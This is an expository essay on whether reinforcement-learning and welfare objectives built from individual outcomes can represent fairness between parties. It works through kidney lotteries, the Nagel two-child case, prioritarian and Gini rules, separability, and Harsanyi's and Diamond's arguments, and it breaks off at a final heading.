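# Whether AI objectives defined over individual outcomes can represent fairness between parties

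## What it means for an objective to represent fairness

An objective is a rule that gives every option a number, so that a person or a machine can pick the option with the highest one. Economists write objectives to compare policies, and engineers write them to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, the number usually measures success at one purpose, such as points in a game or gains on the stock market. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that maximising such a number need not involve fairness to individuals or groups. Fairness concerns how one party fares or is treated relative to another. A number computed from separate results may not be able to reflect a relation between them, and whether it can depends a good deal on what the objective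 scores.

Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The doctors can give it to Ann, give it to Ben, toss a fair coin, or discard it. *From Choice to Chance?*, a paper on the ethics of rescue, reports that many authors in ethics, welfare economics and political science think such cases require a lottery. But the toss still ends with one patient getting the kidney, so an objective that scores only who ends up with it will not rank the toss above giving it directly to Ann or Ben. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967.

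### The terms

A party is a person, user or group whose treatment we compare with that of others. Ann and Ben are parties, and so are the two groups of borrowers in the bank lending simulation that *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) uses to test learning agents. An outcome is anything the objective scores. "Ann recovers" is one outcome, and "Ann recovers and Ben stays on dialysis" is another.

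A utility vector lists how well each party fares in an outcome. If getting the kidney counts as 1 and going without counts as 0, giving it to Ann yields (1, 0), giving it to Ben yields (0, 1), and discarding it yields (0, 0). A social welfare function turns such a vector into one number. For example, the sum is 1 if either person gets the kidney and 0 if it is discarded, while the minimum is 0 in all three cases.

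Reading (1, 0) as "Ann is better off than Ben" assumes a common scale for the two patients' welfare, and the economist Kenneth Arrow held that such comparisons between people are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry sets out several positions between that view and full comparability. Suppose the patients' scales share a unit but not a zero point, so adding 5 to all of Ben's numbers doesn't change what they mean. The gift to Ann is now (1, 5) and the gift to Ben (0, 6). Both total 6, so the two gifts still tie and still rank above discarding the kidney. But after the gift to Ann, the worse-off person is now Ann, even though she has the kidney. Adding people's welfare therefore requires a shared unit, whereas finding the worse-off person requires comparable levels, on which fairness between people often depends. Two people's levels may be comparable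 even when their gains and losses have no common unit.

A lottery is an option that leads to different outcomes with stated probabilities. The toss, for example, leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with probability one half each. Expected utility is the average of the utilities weighted by probability, so Ann's expected utility under the toss is 0.5. This average does not reflect how widely the utilities vary. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a choice between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. An agent that maximises expectation takes the gamble because its expected value is 5.5, although many people would not.

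The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "offer each kidney to whoever has waited longest". A Markov reward is a number assigned at each step that depends only on the current state and action, such as 1 for every completed transplant, regardless of who received the previous one. The return is the total reward over a run. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so with a factor of 0.9, three transplants in a row give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. When a decision affects several parties, Alamdari and colleagues give each party its own reward function, and the list of the parties' returns is a utility vector.

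Much work in the field relies on the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If the hypothesis held without exception, it would also hold for fairness. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines how far Markov rewards can express goals and purposes.

### Ranking the options as the judgement does

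An objective represents a fairness judgement if it scores one option higher than another exactly when the judgement ranks that option higher, and scores two options the same exactly when the judgement ranks them equally.

To represent a view of fairness, an objective must do more than put a fair option at the top. On the common view, the toss is best, the two gifts are equally good but worse than the toss, and discarding the kidney is worst. Expected total welfare is 1 for the toss, 1 for each gift and 0 for discarding. This objective ranks the toss among the best options, but it does not represent the common view, because a hospital that always gave the kidney to Ann would score just as well.

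One might try to repair this by scoring the toss at 1 and everything else at 0. Now the toss is the only best option, but throwing the kidney away ties with giving it to somebody. Skalse and Abate explain why such mistakes lower down matter in practice: in a complex environment a training algorithm seldom finds the best policy, so its product depends on how the objective ranks the imperfect ones. They also show how cheap the weaker standard is. For any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, pay 0 for that action and −1 for every other, and that policy becomes the only optimum. (Policies that randomise are a different matter. If an even mix of "give to Ann" and "give to Ben" is optimal under a Markov reward, then always choosing Ann is optimal as well.)

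Abel and colleagues make a similar case with a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stands still forever. A task also does not have to rank every pair of options. Somebody may be sure that the toss is fairer than a gift and have no opinion about how either compares with discarding. Abel and colleagues allow for this by treating a task as a partial ordering of policies or of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions in a run). The reward then has to match only the pairs that the ordering ranks.

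A harder problem is that "the fair ranking" can mean a ranking by fairness alone or one that also weighs benefit. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness means treating equal claims equally, where a claim is a reason for a person to receive a good that is also a duty owed to that person. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* applies this to cases like the kidney. On this view, discarding the kidney would be perfectly fair. Tossing a coin is second best, because it equalises the patients' chances but not their results, and giving the kidney to one patient without a toss equalises neither. The doctors should still use the kidney, because the benefit outweighs the loss of fairness.

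| Option | Result for (Ann, Ben) | Expected total | Fairness alone | Fairness and benefit together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | (1, 0) | 1 | last | second |
| Give it to Ben | (0, 1) | 1 | last | second |
| Toss a coin | (1, 0) or (0, 1), evenly | 1 | second | first |
| Discard it | (0, 0) | 0 | first | last |

Expected total welfare matches neither ranking. An objective that matched the "fairness alone" column would lead the hospital to waste the organ. Anyone designing a fair system therefore needs to decide first whether its objective should represent fairness alone or fairness weighed against other goods.

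### Why one person's result is not enough

If Ben did not get a kidney, he may have lost a fair coin toss, a doctor may have favoured Ann, or no kidney may have arrived for anyone. A score computed from Ben's result alone is the same in all three cases. To know whether Ben was treated unfairly, we have to know what happened to Ann, and perhaps also what might have happened to her. Piller compares judgements of fairness with the judgement that two people are equally rich, which nobody can check by looking at one person's wealth.

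Not every question of justice depends on comparing people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry, John has been promised a whole pie and is due all of it, however many others would like a slice. An official can also apply the principle that everyone should have enough to live on by checking each person separately. Comparative and non-comparative justice can conflict. Suppose several candidates deserve an honour equally, but there are not enough honours for all of them. Honouring only some is unjust by comparison, while honouring none leaves every candidate with less than they deserve. Some philosophers would also dispute that fairness itself is purely comparative. *Fairness between competing claims*, a reply to Broome, finds problems in restricting fairness to the relative satisfaction of claims. An objective defined over individual outcomes may therefore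 handle promises and minimum standards well, but there is doubt about whether it can represent comparisons between people.

### Adding across people, averaging across worlds, adding across time

Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991; electronic edition 2017) describes good as occurring at "locations" along three dimensions: people, times, and states of nature (the ways the world might turn out). An objective that produces a single number has to combine scores along all three. A common method adds the scores across the parties and the moments of a run, and averages across states of nature, weighted by their probabilities.

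Adding outcomes across people may lose information about how much better off one party is than another. Averaging them across possible worlds may lose information about whether each party had a chance, and adding them across time may lose information about who had to wait and whose turn it is.

The information an objective loses depends on the order in which it combines outcomes and on whether every step is a sum. Alamdari and colleagues describe two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B over four months. The first sends 20,000 a month to A for two months, then the same to B. The second sends 10,000 to each country every month. Both countries end with 40,000 doses under either plan, but the second may seem fairer, particularly if early doses prevent illness. An objective that adds up each country's doses and then takes the smaller total gives both plans a score of 40,000.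 An objective that takes the smaller delivery in each month and then adds up the months gives the first plan 0 and the second 40,000. If both steps are sums, both plans score 80,000 in either order.

Scoring each month by its smaller delivery can miss fairness that emerges over several months. A plan that sends the whole shipment to A one month and to B the next scores 0, the same as a plan that always sends everything to A, because one party receives nothing each month under both. Yet only the alternating plan evens out over time. Alamdari and colleagues note that we might want an unfairness to one party to balance a later unfairness in that party's favour. Reducing each month to a single number makes it difficult to recover who gained and who lost.

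Broome faces the same problem in *The value of living longer* when valuing a population's health. He imagines two countries, each with exactly two people alive at every moment and everyone equally well off, but people in one country live twice as long as people in the other. Every "snapshot" of the two countries is identical. No snapshot shows the length of a life because, like turn-taking and waiting, it is a feature of a stretch of time.

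### Results, worlds and histories

Whether an objective can represent a comparison also depends on how large a unit it scores. The smallest unit is one person's result. An objective that uses this unit scores Ann's result and Ben's separately, then adds the scores. It never compares the two results, whatever formula it uses to convert a result into a score.

Broome responds to this problem with a move he calls dispersion. He argues that if inequality is bad, it is bad for the people who suffer it, and so is already part of how well they fare. On this view, the unfairness to Ben lowers Ben's own score. Broome insists that each use of dispersion needs its own justification. A theorist could divide the value of biodiversity into arbitrary portions and credit one to each person, but would have to know the total value first, so the division couldn't help to find it. Dispersion also changes what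 counts as a "result". Once Ben's score includes unfairness, nobody can calculate it without information about Ann, so the objective is no longer defined over separate results in the narrow sense.

An objective over whole worlds scores the vector of both patients' outcomes together. For example, it might subtract the gap between the patients' outcomes from their total. The gift to Ann, (1, 0), then scores 1 − 1 = 0, whereas an even split of some divisible good, (0.5, 0.5), scores 1. This objective takes into account how Ann's outcome compares with Ben's, but not how their chances compare. The toss ends in either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and both score 0, so its average score is 0, the same as for the gift.

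A whole history includes everything that happened on the way to an outcome. Alamdari and colleagues define fairness over histories, using one function that takes the history so far and returns a list of how well each party is doing, and another that combines these lists into a score. The toss and the transplant that somebody received last month are both events in the history, so an objective over histories can give credit for both. However, the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, so Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a more manageable substitute, a bounded memory in which older events count for less.

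Even a complete history may leave out something that matters to fairness. Skalse and Abate distinguish facts about what happens from facts about what could have happened, and Ben's chance of getting the kidney is of the second kind. If the coin lands in Ann's favour, the history records a toss and then a transplant for Ann. It would record the same events if the coin were weighted to favour Ann nine times in ten, unless the hospital also wrote down the odds.

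## Comparing people: sums of individual scores and the alternatives

Suppose a decision-maker knows for certain how well each person will fare under every option. They must still combine the individual utilities under each option into one number. Some rules for doing this depend on how one person fares relative to another, while others only appear to.

Philosophers have argued about the choice of rule largely through one example. Thomas Nagel devised it, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve put numbers on it in *Equality versus Priority*. A parent must move to either the city or a suburb with two young teenagers, Ann and Ben (not the kidney patients of the same names). Ann is healthy, and Ben will soon develop a serious physical disability. In the city, Ben could get special medical care that would relieve some of its effects, but the family would live in cramped rooms near mediocre schools. In the suburb,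 Ann, who loves nature and sport, would flourish, but Ben would go without the treatment. On a scale where 100 is an uncommonly good life, the city gives Ann 60 and Ben 39, and the suburb gives them 70 and 30. The scale is the same for both children, and a one-point gain benefits a child equally anywhere on it.

### Five rules for two children

Utilitarianism adds the utilities:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

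The suburb wins by 100 to 99.

A prioritarian rule converts each utility into a score before adding:

W = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)

The function f is the same for everyone. It always rises but gets steadily flatter (it is strictly concave), so a point adds less to the total the more its recipient already has. If f is the square root, for example, going from 30 to 39 adds 0.77 for Ben, while going from 60 to 70 adds only 0.62 for Ann, so the city has the higher total.

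Generalized Gini welfare sorts people from worst off to best off and gives each place in the queue its own weight. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use it to train learning agents and write it as

W = ω₁u₁↑ + ω₂u₂↑ + … + ωₙuₙ↑

where the arrows mark the sorted list and the weights are positive and strictly decreasing. With weights of 2 and 1, the city scores 2 × 39 + 60 = 138 and the suburb 2 × 30 + 70 = 130.

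Nash welfare multiplies the utilities together, and maximin takes the lowest one and ignores the rest.

| Rule | City (60, 39) | Suburb (70, 30) | Better option | Level for Ann in the suburb that would make a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 99 | 100 | suburb | 69 |
| Sum of square roots | 13.99 | 13.84 | city | about 72.5 |
| Gini, weights 2 and 1 | 138 | 130 | city | 78 |
| Nash | 2,340 | 2,100 | city | 78 |
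| Maximin | 39 | 30 | city | none |

Four of the five rules favour the city, but this is a gentle test. Ben gains 9 points from the city and Ann loses 10, so a Gini rule picks the city as soon as Ben's points count for more than 10/9 of Ann's. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, quotes Nagel's own version, in which the healthy child stands to gain substantially more than the disabled one. The last column shows how much more each rule would tolerate. Under the square root, Ann's level in the suburb has to rise only from 70 to about 72.5 before the suburb draws level. Under maximin no level is high enough. (That Gini and Nash both give 78 is a coincidence of these numbers.)

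### Conditions on a rule

Economists sort such rules by the conditions they satisfy. All five rules satisfy impartiality, which requires that swapping people's scores make no difference, so that (60, 39) and (39, 60) are equally good.

A Pareto improvement raises somebody's utility and lowers nobody's, and the Pareto condition requires that every such change count as better. Broome calls this condition the principle of personal good. Maximin fails it because, with Ben at 30, raising Ann from 60 to 70 leaves the score at 30. Nash welfare passes as long as everyone is above zero. If one person is at zero, the product is zero whatever the others' utilities are.

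The Pigou-Dalton condition requires that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one count as an improvement if the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses and doesn't end up ahead. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, calls such transfers "non-leaky" and "non-rank-switching". Turning (70, 30) into (65, 35) is one example. The plain sum stays at 100, so utilitarianism fails the condition. The sum of square roots rises from 13.84 to 13.98, the Gini score from 130 to 135 and the Nash product from 2,100 to 2,275. Maximin also ranks (65, 35) higher, but it ranks (10, 30, 70) and (10, 35, 65) equally because the worst-off person has 10 in both.

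In *Lessons from economics*, Broome treats Pigou-Dalton as a satisfactory way to express the value of equality. The condition doesn't settle the two-child case, because moving from the suburb to the city lowers total utility by one point. For example, raising each child's utility to the power 0.9, which is only slightly concave, and adding the results satisfies Pigou-Dalton but still favours the suburb, by 67.12 to 66.88.

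Amartya Sen proposed a revision of maximin called leximin, which compares the second worst-off person in each option if the worst-off are equally well off, then the third, and so on. Leximin satisfies Pigou-Dalton, but Broome points out that no function from utilities to numbers represents it. A numerical objective therefore can't capture leximin across all possible distributions, though it can for a finite set of options if they are numbered in order from worst to best.

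### Adding a third person

The remaining condition is separability. A group of people is separable if, whenever two options differ only in how its members fare, the ranking of the two doesn't depend on how everyone else fares. A ranking is strongly separable if every group is separable.

Testing whether a rule is separable requires at least three people. With only two, as in the two-child case, any rule that satisfies the Pareto condition is separable, because when only Ann's utility changes, Pareto guarantees that more is better whatever Ben has.

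A Gini-weighted sum can reverse its ranking of two options for Ann and Ben when a third person's utility changes, even if that person has the same utility in both options. Suppose Ann and Ben have either 8 each or 4 and 15, and the weights are 3, 2 and 1 from worst off to best off. If the third person has 0, the even split scores 3 × 0 + 2 × 8 + 1 × 8 = 24 and the uneven one scores 3 × 0 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 15 = 23. If the third person has 20, the even split scores 3 × 8 + 2 × 8 + 1 × 20 = 60 and the uneven one scores 3 × 4 + 2 × 15 + 1 × 20 = 62.

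The reversal happens because people change places in the ranking. With the third person at the bottom, Ann's loss of 4 has a weight of 2 and Ben's gain of 7 has a weight of 1, so the loss counts as 8 and the gain as 7. With the third person at the top, Ann and Ben each move down a place and their weights rise to 3 and 2, so the loss counts as 12 and the gain as 14. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 would prevent this reversal by keeping the ratio between neighbouring places constant, but they would allow others. For example, under those weights (8, 8) scores lower than (4, 17) when the third person has 0 and higher when the third person has 10.

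No sum of individual scores can reverse in this way. If the third person has z, the even split scores f(8) + f(8) + f(z) and the uneven one scores f(4) + f(15) + f(z), so f(z) cancels when the two are compared. With square roots, the uneven split is ahead by 5.87 to 5.66 without f(z), and it stays ahead for every z. A more sharply curved function might favour the even split, but it would also do so for every z.

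The economist Gerard Debreu proved a converse. As Broome reports it, a ranking that can be represented numerically is strongly separable exactly when some sum of individual scores represents it. If the ranking also satisfies impartiality, the Pareto condition and Pigou-Dalton, each person's score must come from the same rising, strictly concave function. Anyone who accepts all of these conditions has therefore accepted a prioritarian sum and can choose only how quickly the curve flattens.

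Nash welfare ranks options exactly as a prioritarian sum with f = log does, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking logarithms never changes which of two positive numbers is larger. It is therefore not a counterexample, even though each person's contribution to a product seems to depend on everyone else's. In the three-person test the products are 64z and 60z, so the even split wins for every positive z. (At z = 0 both products are zero, and zero has no logarithm.) Broome generally advises attending to the ranking itself, because many different formulas can represent the same one.

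Maximin fails the test less severely. It ranks the two splits equally when the third person has 0, and ranks the even split higher when the third person has 20. Leximin ranks the even split higher in both cases and is strongly separable.

The structure of the Gini formula is also not obvious from how it is written. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, it equals twice the total utility, minus half the sum of the gaps between every pair of people. For (4, 15, 20), the total is 39 and the gaps are 11, 16 and 5, which gives 78 − 16 = 62, as before. The objective therefore includes comparisons between people. The third person's level affects the choice between Ann and Ben because it affects how far each of them is from that person.

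An egalitarian might want a ranking that violates separability. Enflo (2022), in *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, gives a simplified version of an example of Broome's. Two people can have either 2 each or 4 and 1. If two others have 2 each, the choice is between (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 1, 2, 2), and an egalitarian might think complete equality is worth giving up the extra point. If the two others have 1 each, the choice is between (2, 2, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 1, 1). Both options are unequal, so the same egalitarian might now prefer the larger total, but separability forbids combining that preference with the first one.

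### Priority for the worse off

Nagel wrote that it was more urgent to benefit the disabled child than the healthy one, and called the decision to do so egalitarian. Parfit doubted the label because he suspected Nagel would think it no less urgent to help this child if he had no healthy sibling. If so, Nagel's concern is with how badly off the child is, rather than how he compares with his sibling.

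Parfit named this alternative the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He compared it to the way people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, on the Priority View, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because of that person's absolute level, and it would matter just as much if everybody else were equally badly off or if there were nobody else.

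The Priority View ranks outcomes by the sum of a concave function of each person's well-being. Parfit compares it with the idea that an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. A utilitarian can accept that idea, which is about how resources turn into well-being. The Priority View, which is easily confused with it, adds that a gain in well-being itself matters less morally the more well-being a person already has. Otsuka and Voorhoeve recount that the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson applied a concave function to people's incomes in 1969 and 1970, and that Sen argued in 1973 for applying it to their utilities instead. Broome adds that the Priority View was arguably the standard account of the value of equality in economics well before philosophers took it up.

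Telic egalitarians, as Parfit calls them, hold that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Otsuka and Voorhoeve add the condition that this is through no fault or choice of their own. Hardly anyone thinks equality is all that matters. Parfit compares three populations: everyone at 150; half at 199 and half at 200; half at 101 and half at 200. Someone who cared only about equality would rank the first population best, while a utilitarian would rank it worst. Most egalitarians would rank it between the other two, because they would accept the tiny inequality in the second population when everyone gains at least 49 points, but not the large inequality in the third, where the average rises by only half a point.

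A prioritarian can often reach the same verdict as an egalitarian for a different reason. Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know of each other. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 140. Many people would prefer the second state despite its lower average. An egalitarian can say that the inequality in the first state is bad even though the two groups never meet, while a prioritarian can say that the people at 100 have a stronger claim on our concern. But a prioritarian formula ranks the equal state higher only if it gives enough extra weight to the worse off. Adding up the square roots or logarithms of people's wellbeing still ranks the unequal state higher, whereas scoring each person at −1/u, where u is their wellbeing, ranks the equal state higher. With that formula, one person from each half together score −0.0143 if both are at 140, and −0.0150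 if one is at 100 and the other at 200.

### Levelling down

The main objection to egalitarianism is that it values equality even when equality helps nobody. Suppose Ann, who has 70 in the suburb, develops the same disability as Ben and falls to 30, which removes the inequality between them. If inequality is bad in itself, this change must be good in one respect, although it is worse for Ann and no better for Ben. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection and gives a harsher case, in which somebody blinds the sighted without giving their eyes to the blind. Egalitarians needn't approve of that, since they also care about how well people fare, but they have to say that it would be better in one respect. Many people find that absurd, and the Priority View doesn't imply it.

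Some egalitarians accept the implication. Parfit quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who thinks that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. Temkin denies that this is a reason to blind everybody, because equality isn't all that matters. Otsuka and Voorhoeve also consider it plainly unfair for one person to fare better than another, and they hold that this unfairness disappears even if everyone ends up equally badly off. Other egalitarians can avoid the objection by holding that inequality is unjust only when it results from wrongdoing, but they then have little basis for objecting to inequalities that arise naturally, such as Ben's disability.

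Broome thinks the objection doesn't distinguish between the two views at all. He considers a rule that multiplies utilities in pairs and adds the products, which for three people gives u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃. This rule isn't separable. In the three-person test, it scores the even split higher (64 to 60) when the third person has 0, but the uneven split higher (440 to 384) when the third person has 20. Yet as long as everyone's utility is positive, levelling down raises none of the products, so no part of the formula counts it as an improvement.

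Broome also argues in the other direction, that a prioritarian formula implies a measure of the badness of inequality, which levelling down reduces. The equally distributed equivalent, which Otsuka and Voorhoeve describe, makes this easier to see. It is the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. Under the square-root rule, the suburb's equivalent is 47.9, although its average is 50. The difference of 2.1 measures how bad the inequality is. If Ann falls to 30, the average and the equivalent are both 30, so the difference is zero. Parfit would answer that for a prioritarian this badness is a by-product of caring about the badly off, and that equality has no value of its own. Broome sees no difference, since the badness follows mathematically from the formula.

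That disagreement is about reasons, and two people can disagree about reasons while ranking every option the same way. Enflo observes that a measure of social welfare captures only overall improvements, so an improvement in one respect doesn't affect the measure if something else always outweighs it. Anyone writing an objective mainly needs to know whether the formula ever scores a levelled-down result higher overall.

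Some formulas reward harming the best-off person even when nobody benefits. Enflo works through one that subtracts all the gaps between pairs of people from the total. The distribution (3, 2, 1) scores 6 − 4 = 2, but taking a point from the best-off person gives (2, 2, 1), which scores 5 − 2 = 3. A system that maximised this score would therefore have a reason to take the point. This happens because the formula, written in Gini form, has weights of 3, 1 and −1, and the last is negative. Counting the gaps at a quarter of their size gives weights in the ratio 3:2:1 again. Taking a point from the best-off person then lowers the score, because the total falls by more than the narrower gaps add back. An objective can therefore respond to relative position without rewarding pure loss, provided that every weight stays positive.

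### Whether the two views can share a ranking

Separability may mark the boundary between egalitarians and prioritarians if the levelling-down objection doesn't. A 2015 symposium in *Economics and Philosophy* took up the question. In *Equality versus Priority*, Broome (2015) holds that prioritarianism has an additively separable value function and egalitarianism does not. He supports this with an example that compares risks where people gain or lose together with risks where one gains when the other loses. He thinks the two views must diverge in this example.

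Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, denies that egalitarianism and prioritarianism are so sharply distinct. He distinguishes a ranking from the reasons for holding it, and argues that a person can favor both equality and separability. Some egalitarians and prioritarians may therefore hold the same ranking for different reasons.

Enflo argues that any measure that suits prioritarians also suits egalitarians, and vice versa. If two people have scores of (4, 2) and one of them can receive two more points, giving the points to the worse-off person produces (4, 4) and giving them to the better-off person produces (6, 2). A prioritarian prefers (4, 4) because the points go to the person who had less, and an egalitarian prefers it because it is the more equal of two distributions with the same total. Enflo proves that these two requirements are equivalent in general, and argues that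 a measure need only meet the first to count as prioritarian and the second to count as egalitarian. She also notes that philosophers use the labels inconsistently. Sen, and Broome in his earlier work, presented the sum of a concave function as an egalitarian measure, while Lara Buchak defends a version of prioritarianism with weights that depend on rank, as Gini weights do.

Her proof shows that both camps may use either kind of formula, but the formulas can disagree. The square-root rule and the Gini rule both satisfy her two requirements, yet they rank outcomes differently when the third person has 0. Fleurbaey's point still holds, because an egalitarian who accepts separability can use a sum of individual scores without giving anything up. An egalitarian who thinks that (2, 2, 2, 2) is better than (4, 1, 2, 2) but that (4, 1, 1, 1) is better than (2, 2, 1, 1) can't use such a sum, whatever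 the view is called.

A sum of individual scores can favour the worse off as strongly as anyone likes. In the two-child case it gives Ben the city, and a steep enough function would do so even if Ann stood to gain far more from the suburb. But Ben's 30 adds the same amount to the total whether Ann has 30 or 70, so how far he has fallen behind her never affects his weight in the sum. Among people who are all well off, a gap may barely affect the sum. Under the square-root rule, the difference between 6 and 4 is equivalent to each person losing 0.05 points, and the difference between 106 and 104 is equivalent to each losing about 0.002. With Gini weights of 2 and 1, the equivalent loss is a third of a point each in both cases.

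A rule that responds to people's relative position requires more information. A parent who adds square roots can choose between giving two children 8 each and giving them 4 and 15 by looking only at those children. With Gini weights of 3, 2 and 1, the parent also has to know how a third person is doing, and so has to decide who else to include in the comparison. Parfit thought that if inequality is bad in itself, the natural answer is everyone who ever lives, including Inca peasants and Stone Age hunter-gatherers. A designer who wants to compare only siblings, or only the users of one service, has to justify that boundary, because moving it can reverse a choice affecting two people even when the options for them haven't changed.

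## Fair lotteries: equal chances and equal results

A hospital that tosses a coin for a kidney doesn't know which patient will get it, whereas the parent choosing between the city and the suburb knows how each child will fare. The hospital can therefore apply a welfare function in two ways. Ex ante, it works out each patient's expected utility and then combines those expectations. Ex post, it scores each possible result and then averages the scores. Both methods give the same answer for a plain sum, because the average of the totals equals the total of the averages, but they can give different answers for maximin. Each patient expects 0.5 from the toss, so the ex ante score is 0.5, but the ex post score is 0 because one patient ends up with 0 whichever way the coin lands.

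Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied rules that choose one utility vector from a feasible set. He proved that only utilitarian rules, which maximize a sum of utilities, satisfy both Pareto optimality and a linearity condition, which he interprets in terms of whether the analysis comes before or after the uncertainty is resolved. Egalitarian rules also qualify if a concavity condition replaces linearity and the choice must stay the same when unchosen options are removed.

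### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that anyone who is rational about risk and respects people's preferences has to add up their utilities. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out his theorem with these premises:

1. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.
2. The preferences of a social observer, who ranks lotteries on everyone's behalf, satisfy the same axioms.
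3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If somebody prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the observer prefers it too.

The axioms require a complete and consistent ranking without sudden jumps. They also require independence, which means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two a person prefers. Anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The third premise is the Pareto condition applied to lotteries, which economists call ex ante Pareto because people compare the lotteries before they know the results.

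It follows that the observer ranks every lottery p by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

The weights are positive, but nothing in the premises makes them equal. That takes a further assumption of impartiality.

A two-person example shows why the premises rule out caring about distribution. An impartial observer ranks (2, 0) and (0, 2) equally, so by independence a fair coin toss between them is as good as either one. Under the toss each person expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, so each is indifferent between the toss and getting 1 for certain. By ex ante Pareto, the toss is therefore as good as (1, 1), which means that (2, 0) is also as good as (1, 1). The same steps show that (10, 0) is as good as (5, 5), and in general that only the total matters.

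The utilities in this argument describe which gambles people would accept, and Amartya Sen objected that they may not measure how well off people are. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Utilities of (2, 0) then correspond to well-being of (4, 0), and the argument shows only that well-being of (4, 0) is as good as (1, 1), which a prioritarian could accept. Mongin and Pivato point out that the theorem still yields an additively separable rule without the disputed assumption about measurement. If that rule is about welfare, Harsanyi's premises still exclude Gini weights and maximin.

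### Diamond's objection

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection applies to state dominance, a principle much weaker than the full set of axioms and shared by most theories of rational choice. Under state dominance, one option is at least as good as another overall if its outcome is at least as good in every state of nature (here, heads and tails). When the outcomes are equally good in every state, the principle applies in both directions, so the options are equally good.

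| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Toss a coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

On heads, the two options have the same result. On tails, the gift leads to (1, 0) and the toss to (0, 1), which an impartial observer ranks equally. So the options are equally good in every state, and by state dominance they are equally good overall. Anyone who thinks the toss is better has to give up either impartiality between the results or state dominance. Diamond, who thought the toss better because it gives the second person a "fair shake", concluded that expected utility theory should not bind the social observer. (One could also insist that a kidney won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a kidney handed over without one, in which case the results on heads aren't the same after all.)

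Replacing expected utility with a more permissive theory of risk doesn't help if the new theory still includes state dominance, and Mongin and Pivato note that many do. In *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, Bradley (2022) combines state dominance and impartiality with a Pareto condition that leaves room for concern about inequality. His requirements of rationality are weaker than those of any mainstream theory, yet together with the other conditions they force the ranking of social options to be strongly separable and any given uncertain prospect to be equally good for whoever faces it. Bradley argues that we must either accept these restrictions or abandon the weak conditions on rationality or those on responding to people's good.

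### Aversion to inequality and aversion to risk

If someone drops state dominance but keeps ex ante Pareto, whether they should rank the toss above the gift depends on two quantities, which are easiest to see with money. Suppose either Ann or Ben will get $100 and the other will get nothing.

Let c be the certainty equivalent of the toss, the sure sum that each of them considers as good as an even chance of $100. Let e be the gift's equally distributed equivalent, the sum for which both having e is socially as good as the gift. By ex ante Pareto, the toss is as good as both having c. Since more money for both is better, the toss is better than the gift exactly when c is greater than e, that is, when society's aversion to inequality exceeds the individuals' aversion to risk.

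| How individuals value gambles | How society values distributions | c | e | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By expected money | By the sum of square roots of money | $50 | $25 | toss |
| By the expected square root of money | By total money | $25 | $50 | gift |
| By the expected square root of money | By the sum of square roots of money | $25 | $25 | tie |

The bottom row always applies to Harsanyi's impartial observer, who values distributions with the same functions that the individuals use for gambles. This makes c and e equal, so the toss is never better than the gift. If Ann and Ben differ in their attitudes to risk, the toss is better whenever e is below the lower of their two certainty equivalents, and the gift is better whenever e is above the higher one. If e is between them, the better option depends on how society combines Ann's and Ben's prospects.

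People's attitudes to chance can also make a plain sum favour either the toss or the gift. If an even chance of a kidney is worth only a quarter of a kidney to each patient, because both dislike risk intensely, the toss adds up to 0.5 and the gift to 1. If an even chance is worth 0.6 of a kidney, the toss adds up to 1.2. That could happen if chances, like money, have diminishing value, so that going from no chance to an even chance is worth more than going from an even chance to certainty. A utilitarian could then recommend the toss without caring about equality, but might also recommend a biased coin if the value of extra chances diminished faster for Ann than for Ben.

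### What the independence axiom excludes

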